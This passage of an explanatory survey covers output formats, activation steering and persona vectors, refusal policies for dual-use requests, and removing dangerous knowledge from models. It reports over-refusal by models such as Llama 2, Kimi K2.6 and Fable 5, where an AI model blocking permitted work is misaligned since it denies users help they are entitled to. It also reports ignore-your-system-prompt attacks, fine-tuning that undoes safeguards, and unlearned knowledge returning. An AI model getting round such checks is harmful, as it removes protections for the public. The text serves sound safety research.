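| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Masking didn't cause these drops, some of which are very large, because in this comparison the format came only from the prompt. Broken JSON may explain part of Claude's result, since software could not read 60% of its JSON answers to these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no such errors, so its drop must have another cause.

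Tam and colleagues found one cause when they used JSON mode on a puzzle about the last letters of words. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. A schema that requires the "reason" field to come first prevents this.

"Let Me Speak Freely?" concludes that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but its test of Structured Outputs suggests the opposite. GPT-4o mini solved 91.7% of the mathematics problems with an enforced schema and 87.2% when the prompt only asked for the format. Enforcing the schema also gave better results on the other two reasoning tasks, though one of those margins was tiny. Free text was still best in mathematics, at 94.6%. For classification, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

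The company behind Outlines, .txt, responded with a rebuttal that blamed the prompts. With its own prompts, accuracy rose under enforcement from 77% to 78% in mathematics, from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle, and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking swapped objects. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noted that the company had tested only Llama 3 8B, and he extended the comparison to an OpenAI model. Geng and colleagues reused the rebuttal's prompts with a newer Llama model, and all four tools they tried matched or beat free generation on all three tasks. One of them, Guidance, gained about 3 to 4 points on each task.

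*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested ten models on reasoning and writing in four formats. Most open models lost accuracy, while recent closed models lost almost none. Nearly all of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and little came from the mask that enforced the format. Adding examples to the prompt didn't eliminate the loss, but letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of it.

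Other results vary more. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which strict enforcement made every output valid but cut accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcement should do no harm if the prompt asks for the same format the grammar enforces. In its tests under those conditions, enforcement did better than free generation. This fits with the distortion described earlier, because a clear prompt makes most outputs valid even without the mask.

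The evidence against asking for a format is fairly strong for small and older models, but the evidence against enforcing one is weak. A developer can avoid most of the risk by letting the model reason before it begins the structured answer.

### Valid records with wrong values

A schema can require an age to be a number, but it can't ensure that the age is correct. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON from encyclopedia text, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The models received written transcripts of the scans and meetings, so the test didn't depend on their ability to process images or audio. On encyclopedia text, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in more than 99.9% of cases, but only 82.5% of its values and 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. The best model for each source got 83.0% of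 values right on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings.

In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35". This mistake goes into the database unnoticed, whereas a missing bracket would have stopped the program at once.

Exact matching makes the models look less accurate than they are. A model gets no credit if it writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or if it lists the right items in the wrong order. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores. They included their own company's model, which came sixth overall, but the gap between valid and correct output appears in every model they tested.

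Enforcing the schema made little difference to the accuracy of the values. In a test of three models on the meetings, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 18.0% to 17.3% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement didn't guarantee valid output either. GPT-5.4's share of valid records fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Singh and colleagues don't explain the fall, but they limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and an answer cut off at that limit can lose its closing brackets. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also scores validity and accuracy separately, so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on the other.

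A badly designed schema can introduce errors. If a schema for meeting notes requires a due date for every task and doesn't allow an empty value, the model has to invent a date when nobody set one. OpenAI's example schema for meeting notes avoids this by also accepting "null", which marks a missing value.

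## Changing a trait by editing internal activations

Constrained decoding changes a model's probabilities just before the software samples a token. It can enforce the placement of brackets and field names, but a formal grammar can't exclude a trait such as flattery. Activation steering intervenes earlier, by changing the activations, which are the numbers a model computes before it produces those probabilities. Researchers look for a direction in the activations associated with a trait, then shift the activations along or against that direction as the model writes.

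A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. To make a steering vector, a researcher records the activations at one layer for answers that show the trait and answers that don't, averages each group, and subtracts:

vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of this vector at the chosen layer:

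new activation = old activation + strength × vector

A negative strength suppresses the trait. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) for flattering answers and (2, 1, 4) for plain ones. The vector is the difference, (0, 4, −3). Its length is 5, so its direction is (0, 0.8, −0.6). Multiplying an activation by this direction, number by number, and adding the results gives its projection, which is 3.4 for the average flattering answer and −1.6 for the average plain one. An activation of (1, 3, 2) has a projection of 1.2. Adding the vector at a strength of −0.4 changes the activation to (1, 1.4, 3.2), with a projection of −0.8, much closer to the plain answers.

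Training with a reward changes the model's parameters, and undoing the effect takes more training. With steering, a developer could adjust a single trait by a different amount for each product and remove the adjustment at any time. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a 2024 public demonstration, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model advised a user with $10 to spend it on the toll to drive across the bridge.

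### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, automated this recipe for character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to Lambert, the procedure needs only a description of the trait in plain language. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers questions under instructions that call for the trait, such as sycophancy, and again under instructions that call for its opposite. Their study used 20 questions and five wordings of the instructions. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

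Developers can use the vector to monitor a model without changing it. If the projection of the model's activations onto the vector rises during fine-tuning, the model is probably acquiring the trait. Developers can also use projections to find the training examples responsible.

To suppress an unwanted trait during use, the software subtracts the trait's vector from the model's activations. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Like the instruction in inoculation prompting, the added vector makes the unwanted answers more likely, so the model learns less from them.

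In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) raised the models' trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy still reached 27.9% in the Llama model and 59.8% and 76.4% in the Qwen models, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three. General ability was largely preserved, as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

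Subtracting the vector during use pushed both traits below 6% and mostly kept coherence above 89%, though the Llama model's coherence fell to 40% when Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination most strongly. They tested subtraction on the original models, which showed little of either trait to begin with, so its far better results may not mean it works better than preventative steering. They also ran each setting only once. Preventative steering seems to slow the learning of a trait without stopping it.

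Persona vectors also offer some evidence on where traits come from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. The sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, so in this model preference training weakened a direction that pretraining had created. But a model that is harder to steer into flattery may still flatter as much without steering, so the result doesn't settle what RLHF contributed to cases like the GPT-4o update.

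### Steering compared with asking

A developer who wants a less flattering model can also just tell it in the prompt not to flatter. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The task was to work the concept into answers to ordinary requests. For the steering methods, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five requests per concept and tested it on another five.

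A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1 / concept + 1 / relevance + 1 / fluency)

An answer with two 2s and a 1 scores 1.5, and any 0 makes the whole score 0, so a vector gets no credit for fluent text about the concept that ignores the request. These are the average scores:

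| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small addition to the parameters) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector learned by training) | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Five other steering methods did even worse. Prompting also improved more with model size. On the larger model, it scored about 1.07, while the mean-difference vector scored 0.32 at one layer and 0.16 at the other.

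The same mean-difference vectors detected concepts well. Ranking texts by their projections onto these vectors placed a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted language model did. A direction can therefore detect a trait well without being effective for controlling it, which favours using persona vectors for monitoring rather than control.

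The test may put steering at a disadvantage. Many of the concepts are narrow, such as terms related to apple trees, and a model trained to follow instructions can easily mention apple trees when asked. The training data was also flawed, because GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote those without it, usually in answer to different requests. The difference between the averages therefore includes differences in how the two models write.

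Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later removed that flaw in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by having one model write both answers to each request. On the smaller Gemma model, the mean-difference vector still raised the concept score by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, so the mismatched writers can't have been the main problem.

Better ways of choosing the vector have helped more. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers with and without the concept. They left out the usual pressure to stay close to the reference model, because that model would almost never give the answers they wanted, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their vector scored higher than prompting at one layer of the smallest model (0.756 to 0.698), but lower on the 9-billion-parameter model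 (0.892 to 1.075) and the 27-billion-parameter model (1.269 to 1.547). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used human-tagged forum posts to choose and label sparse autoencoder features, which then performed about as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to undo a developer's instruction, because a vector isn't part of the text and so leaves the user no instruction to contradict. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 behaviours that a program can check, while the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the largest model, the steering vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a ban in the system prompt. When protected only by a prompt, the larger models resisted these attacks less well, probably because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions.

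### What else the vector changes

Stronger steering generally does more damage. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and more. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more harm, when they gave all the side effects equal weight. These results for the smaller model are changes on the same scale of 0 to 2:

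| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned, with a strength that varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

So editing activations produces levels of a trait that a prompt doesn't, but the answers drift from the question. The damage also depends on the prompt's language. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the mean-difference vector's effect on the concept hardly changed, but its loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58.

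One gentler method changes an activation only when it passes a set limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from other characters it can play. If an activation's projection onto this direction drops below a set floor, the method raises the projection to the floor. However, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), floors based on English text don't carry over to other languages.

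The directions for different traits can also overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation by 2 along one also moves it by 0.6 along the other. Tang and colleagues found signs of such a link between hallucination and refusal. After fine-tuning on hallucination examples, the larger Qwen model complied with 91.2% of harmful requests in one safety test. The strongest preventative steering reduced that to 6.3%, a much bigger change than in hallucination. The fine-tuning had probably weakened refusals, and the vector may only have counteracted that effect.

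That side effect was welcome, but steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. In the Llama model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the changes in safety.

### Losing track of the question

Steering can also make a model overlook what the prompt says. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For the token it is processing, the model computes a query, and it compares this with a key for each earlier token. A better match gives that token more weight. Some methods add the steering vector to the queries, which changes each match by

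change in score = strength × (vector · key) / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query. An equal change for every token would leave the weights as they were, but the keys differ, so attention moves. Suppose one token that matters has a score of 4 and 20 unimportant ones have a score of 0. The important token gets 73% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 and raises the others by 1, its share falls to 27%.

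In one example, a steered model said that the price of a pizza was missing from a maths problem that stated it. Luo and colleagues measured such losses on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering it towards truthfulness and three other behaviours. The last three columns below are averages over all four:

| Steering | Truthfulness | School maths | Science questions | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
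| None | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Vector added to layer outputs | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| Vector added to queries | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
| Vector added to queries, repaired | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

The losses are so large partly because the researchers chose the strength that steered best, regardless of the damage. A developer could use a lower strength and lose less, but would also get less of the trait.

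The first attempted repair removed every part of the vector that moved attention. This protected the model's abilities but removed most of the steering, because the vector steers by moving attention. The successful version identifies the few tokens that receive 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks and compares their keys with those of the remaining tokens. It then removes from the vector the main directions that separate the two groups, so attention can still move within each group. It does this only in the 20% of attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) most at risk.

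The repair also helped with long texts. The researchers steered the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks while it looked up a fact in about 16,000 tokens of text. With the ordinary query vector, the model got the format right 36.4% of the time and the fact right 72.6% of the time. The repaired vector raised these rates to 71.6% and 88.2%, though the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering. For a format this simple, a program that adds the quotation marks would be more reliable than either vector.

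The repair doesn't yet apply to persona vectors, because they act on layer outputs. A change there affects queries, keys and other computations at once, so the damage is harder to isolate.

### Use in products

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Anyone who runs an open model can try it, but customers who use a closed model through an API can steer it only if the company provides a control for doing so.

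Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude and called it "a research demonstration only". In October 2024, it published *Evaluating feature steering*, a case study on reducing social bias. Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering a form of controlled damage that is less useful in production than in research. None of the comparisons with prompting used a model with more than 27 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how steering would perform in a leading commercial model. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company had used preventative steering, because the vector is removed before the model is released.

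## Questions in biology and cybersecurity that can serve good or harm

A steering vector changes a model's answers for everyone, but sometimes the right answer depends on who is asking. A programmer may ask a model to find a weakness in a piece of software in order to repair it, and an attacker may ask in the same words in order to break in. Such requests are called dual-use. The model has one distribution of answers for each prompt, so it treats the two people alike unless something beyond the prompt distinguishes them.

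Refusing to help both attackers and defenders would hurt the defenders. In a post on its safeguards, Anthropic notes that security professionals have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. But the harm a model could do has grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test on part of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. The model wrote working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

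Developers therefore try to withhold the details that would help an attacker most and to answer the rest. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
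| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

### Judging a request by its wording

Older safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how coarse this is with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The company's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded more suspiciously, although the answers would have been equally useful to someone planning harm.

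Sensitivity to wording also makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused 21.6%. For GPT-4, the figures were 6.4% and 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to models overreacting to certain words.

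Refusals depended on the system prompt as well as on training. Llama 2 fully refused only 14% of the questions without its original system prompt, though its parameters were the same. Adding a cautious system prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. Without that prompt, the model complied with even the most unsafe requests in the test.

The best models now make far fewer mistakes of this kind. In Anthropic's tests of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. On a matching set of harmful requests, those instructions cut the share of harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%.

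Biology is harder. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested frontier models on benign, borderline and dual-use research prompts, and three of the models refused more than half of the benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of benign prompts and 95.3% of dual-use ones, so the level of risk made little difference to whether it refused. GPT-5.5 refused more of the benign prompts (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%). Together, the models refused 41.8% of dual-use prompts and complied only in part with another 13.5%. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model is cautious about biology in general, without being good at recognising danger.

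### Rewarding a safe partial answer

OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which a model consults a written safety policy, then either answers in full, gives general guidance without practical detail, or declines with a brief reason and some alternatives. The examples leave out the policy text, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

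Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models, each giving a score from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe policy violation gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets a partial score. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not practical instructions. With invented scores, five answers to a question about those methods would compare as follows:

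| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the full instructions would earn 0.50, almost as much as the 0.55 for a bare refusal. The weighted sums in the rubrics described earlier have this weakness.

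The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. The answer with too much detail earns a higher reward than the safe overview because it is 29% more helpful and only 20% less safe. Yuan and colleagues aim for the model to be as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but this reward can favour a small violation that makes the answer much more useful. To prevent that, the safety model has to score even minor violations quite low.

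### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, training data and general ability. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each answer followed OpenAI's policy and rated the safe answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4.

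In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, but a model can gain a point or two without giving any of the harmful information, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a refusal with safety advice, and 3 to one that offers good alternatives. In the other pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though some of this difference may come from its greater ability.

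Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence on the method itself, and in that pair helpfulness improved much more than safety. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair, while GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

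The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the model trained with safe completions was about half a point more helpful on these prompts and no less safe overall. Its unsafe answers were again less severe.

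Language models gave most of these grades, and the safety grades and the training reward were based on the same policy. If the policy wrongly permits some detail, the model learns to give it and the grader marks it as safe. The human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but a reviewer without training in biology could easily miss a dangerous detail. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on its own models and a private sample of user prompts, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly.

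Newer work combines safe completion with other methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to make refusals more constructive, without changing which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Why developers add separate safeguards

Even good training leaves some chance of a harmful answer. In the car-theft example, suppose the reference model gives full instructions half the time, a bare refusal 40% of the time and a broad overview 10% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy raises the overview's share to 98.6%, but about one answer in 220 still contains full instructions. Real models can fail more often when users deliberately try to get past their restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that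 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests of this kind, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse the other 8.5%.

OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, which are separate programs that check for misuse while the model is running. It also looks for signs of abuse afterward. These layers can take account of a user's other conversations, which a single prompt doesn't show. A developer can also make a classifier stricter or more lenient without retraining the main model.

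Anthropic's current classifiers work in two stages. A probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model, which evaluates both the request and the answer. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive.

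Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the company's new system with its first, which cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. The first system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic had described as not statistically significant. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

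A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless query in 2,000 probably doesn't affect all users equally. If 1% of harmless queries concern security or biology and all the errors fall on those, the rate for people in these fields is 5%. Most blocked queries may also be harmless. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of harmful queries, it would block about five harmless queries for every harmful one.

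### The same model with different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted people and organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 launched with the same arrangement for certain biology and chemistry requests. The user may still get an answer, but without the newer model's abilities.

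Fable 5.1 refused almost nothing in Anthropic's over-refusal tests, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science evaluations because they refused most of the questions. The extra safeguards help to explain this apparent conflict, since Anthropic ran its tests without them, though it also used different questions. A low refusal rate for the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the finished product will refuse a biologist's questions.

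Some of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In SC Media's report on the launch, a security researcher at IBM complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had some link to cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, which happened 100% of the time on the ProgramBench test.

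Anthropic set more precise limits for Fable 5.1. The model may look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers more often have to work from the compiled version. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5 does. When the security company Gray Swan tested the safeguards, its automated attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

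OpenAI also restricts the public version of Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The public version helps with secure code review and patching but refuses more advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. Defenders also use such exploits, so OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for users of its Daybreak programme. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk.

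OpenAI warned before the launch that these safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The warning included no false-positive rate, so users can't tell how often to expect such interruptions.

Vetting users gives a company information that the prompt lacks, such as who the user is and whether they have permission to test a system. It works less well for students and independent researchers, who may have good reasons to ask but no employer to vouch for them. Unlike methods that try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, vetting leaves it in the parameters, so the protection depends on the company controlling all access to the model.

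## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers of open-weight models can't vet their users, because they publish the parameters (weights) for anyone to download. Users can switch off any separate classifier and train the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. The company could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

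### Unlikely answers and missing knowledge

Preference training mainly changes how likely a model is to give an answer. A harmful answer may become very rare, but the parameters still hold what the model needs to write it. Casper and colleagues report that later fine-tuning has repeatedly undone safety training of this kind.

If a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, making it more willing to answer would only produce more wrong answers. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering the pretraining data, erasing the knowledge afterwards, or confining it during training to parameters that they later delete.

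### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such threats to create the filter's blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data. A small classifier could then check the remaining documents and put the harmless ones back. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

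The strong version of the filter discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from the final stage, which used 50 billion tokens richer in instructive and specialist text. The weak version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on related but less hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions. These are the results, in percent:

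| Training data | Threat test: multiple choice | Threat test: answers judged separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the models judged each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that lead may reflect test-taking skill. General knowledge scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

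### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed, going through 24,453 papers twice for a total of about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Further training on general text unrelated to biology indicated more clearly the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working after this training. The filtered models' scores on the threat tests did not change, because the models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

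O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be a bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In the later paper on open problems, Casper and colleagues are less sure that getting data would be a meaningful barrier.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

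The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. A capable model could still help a novice understand it, though. For a closed model, the weakness can be useful, because a company could filter the training data and then give vetted users access to a database of the missing papers.

### Erasing knowledge after training

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so researchers have also tried machine unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced one such method along with its test of hazardous knowledge. The method largely preserved general performance but reduced accuracy in related subjects, including introductory virology and computer security.

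The larger problem is that the knowledge comes back. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method of removal | Biology text needed to recover |
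|---|---|
| Unlearning (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to deleted parameters | 92 million tokens |

All four models eventually recovered, but they needed different amounts of data. Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The unlearned model needed only a tenth of that amount, which suggests that it had kept most of its knowledge. The strictly filtered model needed two thirds, so it seems to have learned much of the subject from scratch.

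Even training on unrelated data can bring back knowledge that a model has unlearned, according to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). An organisation that fine-tunes an open model on its own harmless documents could therefore accidentally weaken this safeguard.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

The last row of the table refers to a form of gradient routing. Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the error. Setting some gradients to zero for a piece of text stops that text from changing the corresponding parameters, so developers can choose where the model stores what it learns. In one experiment, *Gradient Routing* (2024) confined the word "California" to a single number in the activations at several layers. That number also became associated with related words that had not been routed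 there.

Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other processing units in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology could update only the reserved parameters. For some of the text on other subjects, they switched those parameters off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

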